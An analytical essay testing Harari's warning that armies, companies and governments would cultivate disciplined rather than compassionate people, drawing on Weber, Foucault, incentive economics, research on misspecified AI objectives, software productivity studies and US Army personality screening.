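# Would armies, companies and governments favour efficient and disciplined people over compassionate and sensitive ones?

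## The claim, its terms and its five premises

Large organisations favour some human traits over others when they choose, train and reward people. Sociologists have asked for more than a century whether armies, firms and state offices favour efficient and obedient people at the expense of compassionate ones. The best-known recent form of this worry comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, told political and business leaders at the World Economic Forum that governments, corporations and armies would probably use technology to "enhance human skills that they need", such as intelligence and discipline, while neglecting compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality. The result might be "a race of humans who are ..." but lack those other qualities.

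The passage is only a few sentences long and comes somewhat past the middle of a speech that is mostly about automation, surveillance and the need for countries to cooperate. Harari immediately added that this was "not a prophecy" and that technology never determines a single result. He pointed out that people in the twentieth century had used the same industrial machines to build fascist, communist and liberal societies. A little later he described how distrust between countries might lead to a bad outcome. Each country says that it does not want to engineer babies genetically, but it cannot trust its rivals to hold back, so it goes first. He proposed global agreement as the remedy. The warning is therefore about what organisations may do if nobody restrains them.

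### Harari's earlier and later versions

Harari gave most of the reasoning earlier, in *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016). He argued that people are learning to alter minds without knowing the range of states a mind can have. Psychologists have mainly studied the mentally ill and a narrow sample of healthy people from rich Western societies. Without that knowledge, engineers would upgrade whatever abilities the economy and the state happen to need, while "neglecting and even downgrading other abilities".

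Harari supported this with three abilities he thought people had already begun to lose. Foragers could smell fear on a companion, but smell is no use for judging the mood of a nation, so people in large societies came to use brain areas that once processed odours for reading and mathematics. Foragers also paid full attention when eating a mushroom, because a slight difference in flavour could mean poison, whereas a modern shopper eats in front of the television. Many cultures also trained people to remember and steer their dreams, a skill few now practise. Harari wrote that these losses "maybe" made life poorer, but that they were worth it for the economic and political system.

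His present-day example was a US army "attention helmet", which passes weak currents through the scalp to help the wearer concentrate. He suggested that it might also reduce empathy and the ability to live with doubt, and compared it to a busy friend who answers a distressed phone call with two options and a recommendation. The evidence here is slight. Open Source Ecology's page of excerpts from *Homo Deus* includes the book's account of Sally Adee, who wore such a device in a shooting simulator, hit every attacker and described a sudden silence in her head. That is one person's report about marksmanship and mood, with no measurement of empathy.

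*Homo Deus* also has a darker variant, in which the system would come to favour downgraded humans because they lack qualities that get in its way. Harari wrote that the brightest goat in the herd gives the farmer the most trouble, and that farming therefore dulled the minds of animals. In a talk the next year, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017) transcript, he blamed ignorance instead. People who do not understand what keeps a mind in balance might cause an "internal ecological disaster" without any organisation wanting one. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Harari (2018) compared modern people to dairy cattle, which give enormous amounts of milk but are less agile, curious and resourceful than their wild ancestors. He wrote that we are now creating "tame humans" who yield data instead of milk. He proposed that for every dollar and minute spent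 on improving artificial intelligence (AI), people should spend another on developing human consciousness, including wisdom and compassion.

These versions differ on what is lost. The goat and the cow become less intelligent, while the humans in the Davos speech become more intelligent but lose their compassion. Domestication is Harari's most solid evidence, but it bears on a different claim from the one he made in 2020. Breeding animals for milk and docility may well make them duller, but that is weak evidence about whether making people more intelligent and disciplined would make them less compassionate.

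Harari does not appear to have repeated the 2020 claim in the same form. In 2021, in CBS News' *Yuval Noah Harari on the power of data, artificial intelligence*, he talked about re-engineered bodies and brains and about humanity splitting into biological castes, but not about discipline or compassion. At Davos in January 2026 he came close to reversing the 2020 claim that organisations would let sensitivity go. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argued that AI will take over everything made of words, and that the place left for humans depends on how much they value non-verbal feelings and wisdom that words cannot express. On that view, sensitivity is perhaps the one thing people would have left to offer. His later warnings concern machines that outgrow human understanding. In August 2026, in Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari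 on the economic and political perils of AI*, he expected people to hand finance to AI systems whose decisions they cannot follow, and by October, in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he was calling his greatest fear "collective dementia".

### Two older versions: Weber and Foucault

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote about the same tension in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. He used "bureaucracy" to mean administration by trained, salaried officials who work in a hierarchy and follow written rules. He thought it was more precise, faster and cheaper than every older kind of administration, much as a machine outperforms handwork. He also thought it works better the more it is "dehumanised", meaning the more completely officials keep love, hatred and all other incalculable feelings out of their work. In his view, a modern state needs detached experts in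 place of feudal lords, who acted from sympathy, favour or gratitude.

Weber was describing the office, and his claim doesn't cover the official's private character. A tax inspector who treats every file alike may still be sensitive at home. Detachment also has benefits, since it keeps out favouritism and spite as well as pity, and a petitioner without connections does better under rules than under an official's moods. In another part of the book, Weber defined discipline as the methodically trained and exact execution of an order, with all personal criticism suspended. He traced it to armies and saw the large factory as the second great institution that trains people in it. He did worry about character in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1904 and 1905. Near the end, he imagined the last products of this development as "specialists without spirit, sensualists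 without heart", who closely resemble Harari's race of humans, though Weber's vision didn't involve biotechnology.

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault asked how institutions produce disciplined people. The chapter on "docile bodies" in his *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens by comparing soldiers from two periods. In the early seventeenth century, a recruiter could recognise the ideal soldier by his bearing, his straight head and his broad shoulders. By the late eighteenth century, officers believed they could make a soldier out of almost any peasant. They assigned each man a place, divided his day by a timetable, broke the handling of a musket into small timed movements, watched him, examined him and ranked him against the others. Schools, hospitals and workshops used the same methods. Foucault's central claim was that discipline makes people both more useful and more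 obedient, and that each effect produces the other, as when the drill that makes a man fire faster also makes him easier to command.

Foucault's account of the drill supports Harari's argument by showing that organisations could reshape conduct on a large scale long before anyone could edit a gene or put electrodes on a scalp. But Foucault wrote about bodies, habits and obedience, and his account does not settle whether the drilled soldier also became less kind.

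### What discipline and sensitivity mean

From here on, discipline means reliable and sustained execution of assigned tasks, including obedience to orders. Sensitivity means the traits that Harari thinks are at risk: compassion, aesthetic feeling, and spiritual or reflective depth. These traits may not occur together, since a person can be deeply moved by music and still be indifferent to other people.

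Psychologists have measures for some of this. They commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the "Big Five", which they arrived at by finding out which descriptions of people tend to go together. Two of the five, extraversion and neuroticism, matter less here. The other three are these:

- Conscientiousness is the tendency to be orderly, persistent and dutiful. It is the nearest match for discipline.
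- Agreeableness is the tendency to care about other people, to trust them and to cooperate. Compassion belongs here.
- Openness to experience covers curiosity, imagination and responsiveness to art and ideas. Aesthetic feeling belongs here.

Compassion and sensitivity both have counterparts in the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used questionnaire that Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017. It divides each of the five traits into three narrower ones, with "compassion" under agreeableness and "aesthetic sensitivity" under openness. Spirituality fits less well. It overlaps somewhat with openness, and some psychologists have proposed treating it as a sixth trait.

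Obedience is also hard to match to a single trait. An older questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae counts compliance, meaning a readiness to give way in a conflict instead of fighting, as part of agreeableness. The disciplined person in Harari's warning therefore needs conscientiousness to work steadily and, to some extent, agreeableness to give way. An army that looked for obedient recruits by testing for agreeableness might end up with more compassionate ones too. The definitions alone don't guarantee that discipline and sensitivity are opposed, so this has to be established by measurement.

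### Three routes and three outcomes

Harari speaks of technology that "enhances" people, but enhancement is one of three ways an organisation can end up with more disciplined people. Selection means choosing among existing people, embryos or copied minds by their traits. Enhancement means using a drug, a device, a training technology or a genetic change to raise someone's abilities beyond what good health requires. Adaptation means people changing their own conduct to fit what they believe is rewarded.

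An infantryman might shoot well, keep his kit in order and lie awake over a farmhouse that his section shelled. A nurse whose agency counts home visits per hour might usually stay an extra quarter of an hour with a widower who has nobody else to talk to.

The army could have used selection, by giving recruits a questionnaire and taking a calmer man instead of the sleepless soldier. This changes nobody's conscience. The sleepless man becomes a lorry driver, and the country has as much compassion as before, but less of it is in the army. (Choosing among embryos is different, because it decides who will exist.) Or the army could keep him and use enhancement, such as a pill that holds his attention on the target. Adaptation needs no action on anyone's body. The nurse sees her name near the bottom of a ranking on the office wall and begins to leave the widower on time. Her conduct has changed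 but, at least at first, her compassion has not, and an observer who looked only at her timesheet could not tell whether it had.

Three things can then happen to the trait itself. In the mildest case the organisation neglects it and it stays unchanged. The agency ignores the nurse's extra quarter of an hour, and she goes on giving it in her own time. In another case the trait declines as a side effect. After five years of short visits the nurse no longer notices which patients are lonely, or the soldier's pill steadies his aim but also dulls his response to a prisoner's face, though the doctor who prescribed it did not intend this. In the harshest case the organisation deliberately suppresses the trait. An officer decides that guilt reduces firing time and orders a drug against it, or a manager dismisses the nurse for lingering.

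Harari's examples cover all three outcomes, and he moves between them without saying so. At Davos he used the word "neglecting", which describes the mildest outcome. His account of smell and dreaming describes a side effect, and his example of the troublesome goat describes suppression. A reader who accepts the first outcome can easily feel that she has accepted the others too.

### The argument in five premises

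Harari never set his warning out as a formal argument. Written as one, it needs something like these premises:

1. Organisations value people by their measurable contribution.
2. Sensitivity contributes little to what organisations measure.
3. Traits that organisations leave out decline.
4. Organisations will have the means to shape people.
5. Nothing offsets the pressure.

From these it follows that armies, companies and governments will tend to produce people who are more disciplined and less sensitive.

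Any of the premises can fail while the others hold, and the conclusion then does not follow. If organisations keep people for reasons other than measured output, as a regiment may keep a chaplain whom the men love, there is no steady pressure in any direction. If they do go by measured output, the measures may still capture sensitivity. For example, if the agency paid its nurses partly by what patients report about their care, the nurse's quarter of an hour with the widower would raise her pay. Without the means to shape people, organisations can only sort them, which gives a cold army inside an unchanged population, far from a "race of humans". The premise about offsets covers everything outside the organisation: parents who want kind children, laws that forbid the drug, machines that take over the obedient work. Competition could in turn weaken these offsets, a possibility that the philosopher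 Nick Bostrom has worked out in evolutionary terms. When Harari adds the caveat that people can still choose differently, he is declining to assert that nothing offsets the pressure.

The argument depends on all five premises, which makes it more fragile than it sounds when stated briefly. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about one in six. The premises are surely not independent. Fierce competition, for example, would both push organisations towards measurement and weaken the offsets, which raises the joint probability. Still, if each premise is merely plausible, this argument alone does not make the conclusion likely.

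The premise that omitted traits decline is the easiest to miss in Harari's wording. Suppose a population averages 50 on a scale of discipline and 50 on a scale of compassion, and a programme raises discipline to 60 but ignores compassion. Compassion is now a less prominent part of people's character, and perhaps a less admired one, but its average is still 50. For people to "lack compassion", that average has to fall, and neglect lowers it only if something else is pulling it down.

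Favouring one trait might weaken another in several ways. A trait may weaken without practice. Training in one thing may take up the hours in which people would have learned another. Or the two traits may share causes in the genes or the brain, so that a change to one shifts the other, which breeders call a correlated response. Harari relies mainly on lack of practice, and his evidence for it is thin. He offers no measurements of smell, attention or dreaming across the centuries, and he writes that early humans "probably" made much use of their noses. He also says that present-day hunter-gatherers can still smell differences between people and between emotions. That suggests that town-dwellers don't train the skill, and perhaps could, more than that the species has lost the capacity. The comparison between smell and compassion is also weakened by how often people use each. An office worker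 may go for weeks without needing her nose, but her children, friends and ageing parents need her compassion every day, even if her employer doesn't measure it.

If organisations deliberately suppressed sensitivity, this gap would not matter, because they would not have to wait for the trait to fade on its own. But the claim would then need a stronger premise about how sensitivity affects work. Compassion would have to harm the organisation enough to justify the effort of removing it, not merely contribute little to the figures. The soldier's sleepless nights, for example, would have to make him a worse soldier.

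## Why organisations reward what they can measure

Harari's argument assumes that organisations value people by their measurable contribution. Economists have studied a version of this idea for decades. One of their best-known results, which partly contradicts it, is that an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks may do best not to base pay on any of the measurements.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employment contracts so often fixed the wage when existing theory implied that employers should tie pay to any output they could observe. They argued that a job usually contains several tasks, and that pay affects how a worker divides her attention between them as well as how hard she works. Their example was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while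 opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography pupils the test answers to improve her own rating.

### The nurse's ten hours

In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. He pays her a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output. An hour on one task tires her as much as an hour on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that she is content to work up to some number of hours without a bonus and needs extra pay only beyond that point.

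An example with invented figures illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning. In it, the home-visiting nurse will willingly work ten hours for a salary. She can spend them on visits, at two an hour, or on comfort, such as sitting with the widower after she has dressed his leg. The first eight hours of visits reach everybody who needs treatment that day and are worth £40 each to the agency. Further hours of visits go to patients who could have waited and are worth £20 each. The first two hours of comfort are worth £50 each, because frightened patients call ambulances, and further comfort adds nothing.

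The nurse earns the same salary however she divides her day, so she is willing to divide it as her manager asks. Suppose the agency then adds a fee of £10 per visit but pays nothing extra for comforting patients. An hour of visits now earns her £20 more than an hour of comforting patients and is no more tiring, so she spends both of her comforting hours on visits instead.

| | Hours of visits | Hours of comfort | Visits recorded | Value to the agency |
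|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 8 | 2 | 16 | £420 |
| Fee per visit | 10 | 0 | 20 | £360 |

The agency's records now show a quarter more visits, but the agency is £60 worse off. In the model, it does best with no fee, because even at ten pence a visit she would earn more by visiting than by comforting, and would still give up comforting.

The fee might also make her work longer. Three more hours of low-priority visits would make up the £60, but they would exhaust her, and the agency would have to pay her for that. Holmstrom and Milgrom rule this out by assuming that the unmeasured task is essential, so a job done without any of it is worthless. Flat pay is then the best contract even if the employer measures the other task perfectly. Their example was a builder remodelling a house. The client could easily include a bonus for finishing on time in the contract, but not one for courtesy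 or attention to detail, and a builder rushing to finish will neglect both.

Real nurses are not indifferent between the two kinds of hour, and many would give up some money to stay with the widower. The model can handle this too. Suppose the nurse gives some comfort for its own sake. Leaving aside errors of measurement, the best bonus for an hour of visits is then:

B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value of one more hour of visits, B₂ is the value of one more hour of comfort, and k is the number of hours of comfort lost for each added hour of visits. If B₁ is £20, B₂ is £50, and each added hour of visits takes away 24 minutes of comfort, then k is 0.4 and the best bonus is 20 − 0.4 × 50, which is zero. But k can also be negative. A patient who trusts the nurse may keep still while she dresses his leg, so a nurse who wants to make more visits has a reason to win his trust first. If each added hour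 of visits brought 24 more minutes of comfort, k would be −0.4 and the best bonus would be £40. Whether paying for output reduces kindness therefore depends on whether kindness competes with the measured work or helps it.

This weakens the premise, since an employer who understands the problem has a selfish reason not to base rewards on counts. But flat pay doesn't remove the demand for obedience. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can get workers to focus on a task either by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives. They predict that an official on a fixed wage will face tighter limits on personal business during working hours than a salesman on commission, because the commission already keeps the salesman selling. The agency that stops paying per visit may still let its nurse spend two hours comforting a patient, but impose more rules on the rest of her day. It also has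 to stop rewarding visits in other ways, because promoting the nurses who rank highest would have the same effect as paying per visit.

### What happens to the qualities left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more extreme case. The designer of an AI system usually cannot write down everything she cares about when she gives it an objective. In their model, the designer wants more of every attribute of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. The system changes the world step by step to raise its score. Because resources are limited, it eventually has to reduce some attributes to increase others.

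They proved that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose the process had settled with one omitted attribute still above its minimum. The system could then improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching that minimum need not be a bad outcome. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. Roughly, the theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, however bad an outcome one names, the system will end up with a worse one if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

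Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system pushes each of these to about 7.1. Assuming the other two cannot go below zero, the total ends at about 14. In their simulation the total rose at first and fell only later, so a designer who checked early would have thought the objective was working.

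Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved all this about AI objectives. Here it is applied by analogy, with an army or a company in place of the AI system and people's characters in place of the world. The analogy holds only to the extent that the proof's assumptions fit human traits.

The shared limit is the most important of these assumptions. It fits the nurse's hours well, because she cannot spend the same quarter of an hour with the widower and on the road, but it fits her character much less well, because nothing suggests that being persistent uses up kindness. If an army chooses the 100 most disciplined of 1,000 applicants, and discipline is unrelated to compassion, the recruits will be about as compassionate on average as the applicants. Compassion would fall as a correlated response only if the two traits were negatively linked, and it would reach its minimum only if they were almost perfect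 opposites.

The theorem also assumes an optimiser that always prefers more of what it counts, never stops and never changes its objective. An army probably wants enough discipline rather than as much as possible, and a recruiter who has found a good enough candidate stops looking. So the analogy is weak for a single employer, though stronger for a market in which rivals keep raising the standard.

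The AI system in the model also optimises only its score, whereas organisations act through people who have consciences. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared AI objectives with employment contracts, both of which leave most things out. They argued that human agents fill the gaps by taking into account what their community regards as wrong. For example, a nurse knows that she shouldn't leave a crying man alone, even if her contract doesn't mention it.

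Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two remedies. One is to make the system hold constant every attribute that the objective omits. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. Each can guarantee improvement under suitable conditions, and together they lead to the best attainable state. An agency would be using something like the second remedy if it noticed that comfort was falling and began to pay for what patients reported about their care. But the model assumes that the designer can see the whole state of the world at each update, and that the system changes it slowly enough for her to react. Either condition may fail for an agency whose only information about its patients is the number of visits.

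### When people adopt the measure as their own goal

So far the nurse has responded to pay but kept her own values. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a deeper effect, which he calls value capture. It occurs when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming works in a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning. One of his examples is a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

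Nguyen's main case is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the ranking, schools had different missions, and some concentrated on serving poor or minority communities. The ranking formula gave no credit for this, and a school that slipped quickly lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen thinks many administrators were only following incentives and may have kept their values. Students changed more. Earlier applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal career before choosing a school, but after the ranking most seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

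People can use a number as a rough guide without value capture if they check it against what they really want and can drop it. Nguyen, for example, chased difficulty grades when he took up rock climbing and was miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead. He also describes a partial form of value capture, in which people still state their old values but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. A nurse affected this way would still say she went into nursing to look after people, but would judge how good her day was by the number of visits.

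This would add to Harari's argument a change in people that outlasts the reward, which the multitask model lacks. If the agency abolished its fee, a nurse who had only been responding to money would go back to the widower, while a captured nurse would keep following the measure. Good evidence of capture would therefore show people pursuing a measure without being rewarded for it. The law school case falls somewhat short, because employers look at rankings too, and a student who wants the highest-ranked school may simply want a job. Nguyen's better evidence is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers attached no reward to it and published it with long warnings that it was a gross simplification. Governments still became intensely concerned with their position, though prestige is itself a kind of reward.

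Nguyen extended the argument in his book *The Score*, published in January 2026. According to reviews quoted by the publisher, Penguin Random House, its central question is why scoring systems free people in games but deaden them in institutions. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the book, Nguyen follows the historian Theodore Porter in explaining that administrators like numbers, even ones they know are poor, because numbers let them avoid responsibility for decisions. Officials still use their own judgement, but earlier in the process, where few people look. In 1948, for example, the US National Park Service valued a visitor's enjoyment of nature at 12.5 cents a day, then built a careful calculation of costs and benefits on that figure.

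Nguyen's account also suggests which qualities organisations are likely to leave out. He thinks large-scale measurement works for things that stay the same from place to place, can be counted mechanically and involve no value judgement. It tends to miss whatever takes skill or sensitivity to recognise. Compassion meets none of the three conditions, since ten minutes of silence may be kind to one patient and cold to another, and only an attentive observer could tell which. Many kinds of discipline meet them easily. For example, a clock can record when someone arrives.

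### Two studies of programmers

Two 2026 studies of software companies, though not about compassion, show how poorly a measure can reflect the work behind it. Software companies are useful examples because they record nearly every step of their work and AI tools have recently made one step much faster than the others.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. Active developers' average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

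A public target gives people a reason to cheat, so He and colleagues looked for signs of it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, which suggests that they were not using maintenance to pad the count. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that the company later undid did not rise. He and colleagues concluded that the developers had done more work, though none of these checks could measure its value.

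The target left out human review, which did not keep pace with the code. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, so the same written attention was spread over far more code. The theorem describes an omitted attribute falling as the counted one rises. This case is closer to neglect than to that kind of decline, because the share of code reviewed fell without reviewers becoming less careful.

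Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools together, developers saved 180% more batches of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. AI agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. The researchers also found that new apps had multiplied on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown.

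A manager who judged programmers by how many batches of changes they made would think they were producing nearly three times as much, when they were releasing about 1.3 times as much. This can happen without anyone gaming the measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review, test and polish what AI tools write. Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes Demirer as calling some of these bottlenecks "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI does not yet do well, so they don't prove that human sensitivity is indispensable. The app figures are also hard to interpret, since the new apps may be poor or people may not have found them yet.

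### Judgement, colleagues and weak incentives

Some organisations act as if they know that their measures are incomplete. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. In their model, a hired manager with a sales bonus would run down a restaurant that somebody else owns, whereas a franchisee also cares what the restaurant will be worth in ten years. Factories seldom used piece rates, and those that did often inspected quality closely.

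That evidence dates from 1991, and recording output has become much cheaper since. In the model, though, cheaper counting doesn't justify paying by the visit while comfort can't be measured. An employer who strengthens rewards merely because the data are available is making the mistake that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. A warehouse that rewards picking speed, for example, may learn about the injuries only later.

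Flat pay works when people will do a decent day's work without a bonus and the unmeasured part of the job matters a great deal. But the employer loses the extra effort a bonus would have encouraged, and, as the comparison between the official and the salesman suggests, flat pay tends to lead to more rules.

Subjective appraisal means that a supervisor judges the whole of someone's work, including what no one counts. It works when the supervisor sees the work up close and knows enough to judge it. A supervisor who spends a day on the road with the nurse will learn more about her than from a year of timesheets. But such days are expensive, and appraisal allows the favouritism that Weber praised rules for preventing. Staff may also put their effort into pleasing the supervisor. And, as Porter argues about officials, a judgement is harder to defend than a number when a rejected candidate complains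 or a journalist asks questions. The premise is therefore most plausible for large public bodies and for any organisation where the people who decide are far from the people they judge. It is less plausible for a ward sister with eight nurses, who can see kindness and reward it.

Review by colleagues has a similar strength, because they know the work, but it takes time they could have spent on their own output. At the software company, the typical reviewer responded to the extra load by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, as well as for output. That would help, although a count of comments is also a proxy, and reviewers can write empty ones.

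Holmstrom and Milgrom's last remedy is to split the job. The employer gives the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on flatter pay. The agency could pay one nurse by the visit and employ a second on a salary to sit with lonely patients. The fee would then not discourage the second nurse from staying to comfort them, but she would have to make a separate journey to the same house. The remedy fails when the two tasks are inseparable, as when a patient talks about his fears only while the nurse is bandaging his leg. Splitting the job would also preserve a post for a compassionate person, but none of her work would appear in the agency's figures, so a manager who had to cut one of the two posts would find hers much harder to defend.

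## What armed forces want from soldiers

Harari's argument also depends on sensitivity contributing little to what organisations measure, which is most plausible for armies. Soldiers have a legal duty to obey lawful orders, and one who feels too much sympathy for the enemy may not shoot. If even armies need compassion, the premise will look even weaker for hospitals and shops. Armies also keep unusually good records of their recruits.

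### What the US Army tests in recruits

Since 2009 the US Army has given many applicants a personality test called the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, or TAPAS. Applicants read up to 120 pairs of statements and choose the statement in each pair that is more like them. The designers paired statements that sound about equally admirable, so applicants can't easily work out which answer the Army would prefer.

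*Tier One Performance Screen Initial Operational Test and Evaluation* (Knapp and Kirkendall, 2018) lists 26 traits that TAPAS can measure. Several concern discipline, such as responsibility, self-control and "non-delinquency", which means keeping rules and not challenging authority. Others concern sensitivity, such as "consideration", which describes affectionate, compassionate and caring people, and "aesthetics", which describes people who enjoy art and music more than most. But each applicant answers questions on only 13 or 15 of the traits, and none of the forms the Army used between 2009 and 2016 included consideration, aesthetics or "virtue", which covers honesty and helping strangers.

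That looks like what Harari warned about. But the same questionnaire forms left out curiosity and ingenuity, which an army might want, and included selflessness, cooperation and tolerance of other cultures. The Army could therefore find out whether generous recruits did better or worse than others. Knapp and Kirkendall compared the scores with results from initial training. In the table, 1 would mean that a trait predicted the result perfectly, 0 that it did not predict it at all, and a minus sign that people with more of the trait tended to have less of the result.

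| Trait | Fitness test | Overall motivation | Trainers' overall rating | Any disciplinary incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditioning | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Achievement | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Responsibility | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Non-delinquency | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Cooperation | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Selflessness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

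Selflessness predicted none of these results, which supports the premise. But non-delinquency predicted almost nothing either, even about who would get into trouble. Recruits who already exercised and worked hard did best. On these figures, the Army has no more reason to select for non-delinquency than for selflessness, and no reason to select against either.

The figures have weaknesses. Trainers often disagreed about the same recruit, which makes any link between a trait and their ratings look weaker than it is, and the recruits reported their own disciplinary incidents. More importantly, nobody recorded how a recruit would treat a prisoner or a frightened villager, so although selflessness doesn't help anyone run two miles, we learn little about its value at a checkpoint.

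TAPAS is also a weak tool for shaping an army. The combination of its scales that best predicted motivation had a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between recruits. It did not improve predictions of job knowledge, which the Army's aptitude test already predicted fairly well. The Army's main use of it was narrow. As a researcher explained in the U.S. Army's *Personality test helps ensure civilians are compatible for Army life*, applicants in the lowest aptitude category had to take the test, and the Army turned away those who scored below the 10th percentile. Such a rule screens out a few poor prospects but does not select for character among the rest.

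Personality may differ more between jobs. Nye, White and colleagues (2020) found in *Non-Cognitive Tools for Military Occupational Specialties Qualification* that infantrymen scored a little over a quarter of a standard deviation above the average Army applicant on physical conditioning and courage, and about an eighth below on selflessness. The gap in selflessness is too small to notice in a platoon. Some of it may also reflect sex rather than job, because the infantry was all male at the time and the comparison group included women, who tend to score higher on traits of this kind.

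The Marine Corps may go further. Gordon (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes* that it was analysing the TAPAS results of every recruit through fiscal year 2028, after studying more than 100,000 Marines. The Corps's senior enlisted leader wants to follow people through their careers, find the traits that successful leaders share, and recruit people who have them. A spokeswoman defined success as trainability, job performance and a low risk of "adverse separation", which broadly means leaving on bad terms. Abusing a prisoner could lead to adverse separation, but only if somebody reported it.

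### Screening commanders for cruelty

For several years the Army asked much more searching questions about its officers. Until 2019, boards of senior officers chose battalion commanders based on the candidates' files. In Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*, a former officer said that the comments that mattered averaged 18 words per evaluation, and that a board generally read five evaluations. Superiors wrote all of them, so an officer who charmed his colonel could do well even if he terrorised his captains.

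The Command Assessment Program, which began as a pilot in 2019, put candidates through five days of tests and interviews. According to Army documents quoted in *Army cancels Biden-era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias* (Fletcher, 2025), the psychological tests covered emotional intelligence and self-awareness as well as conscientiousness. The Army also collected anonymous ratings from each candidate's peers and subordinates. In *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army*, McConville and McGee (2019), the generals who promoted the programme, report that an officer who had come last of 30 on the old list came first in the new assessment.

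Lieutenant Colonel Audrey Hurdle went through the Army's command assessment in October 2020 and learned that it considered her unready for command. In Task & Purpose's *How being passed over for command taught this Army officer to lead*, she explained that the usual reasons were poor fitness or "toxic" leadership, and that her fitness was fine. She concluded that colleagues had found her aggressive when she meant to be assertive, and she spent a year working on it. In her case, an organisation's assessment pushed an ambitious officer to become gentler, a direction of adaptation that Harari did not consider.

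The Army adopted the programme because its leaders thought that abusive commanders damaged units, not out of compassion. Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, said that the priority was screening out "counterproductive leadership behaviors". Screening out bullies is also very different from favouring compassionate people. A cold but correct officer would pass, and so would one who was kind to his own soldiers and indifferent to everybody else.

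According to the U.S. Army's *Army publishes directive establishing the Command Assessment Program* (2025), the Army made the programme permanent on 16 January 2025, days before a new administration took office. By early September it had cancelled the programme and gone back to relying on files. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "Good riddance", as Fox News reported, and said that promotion would depend only on merit and performance. A defender replied in Army Times' *Defending the Army's Command Assessment Program* (2025) that the point of the programme had always been high standards for commanders. Fletcher reports that 54% of officers opted out in 2024, compared with an average of 40% in 2019, but gives no reasons. An officer might decline because he distrusted the process or because he feared what his subordinates would write.

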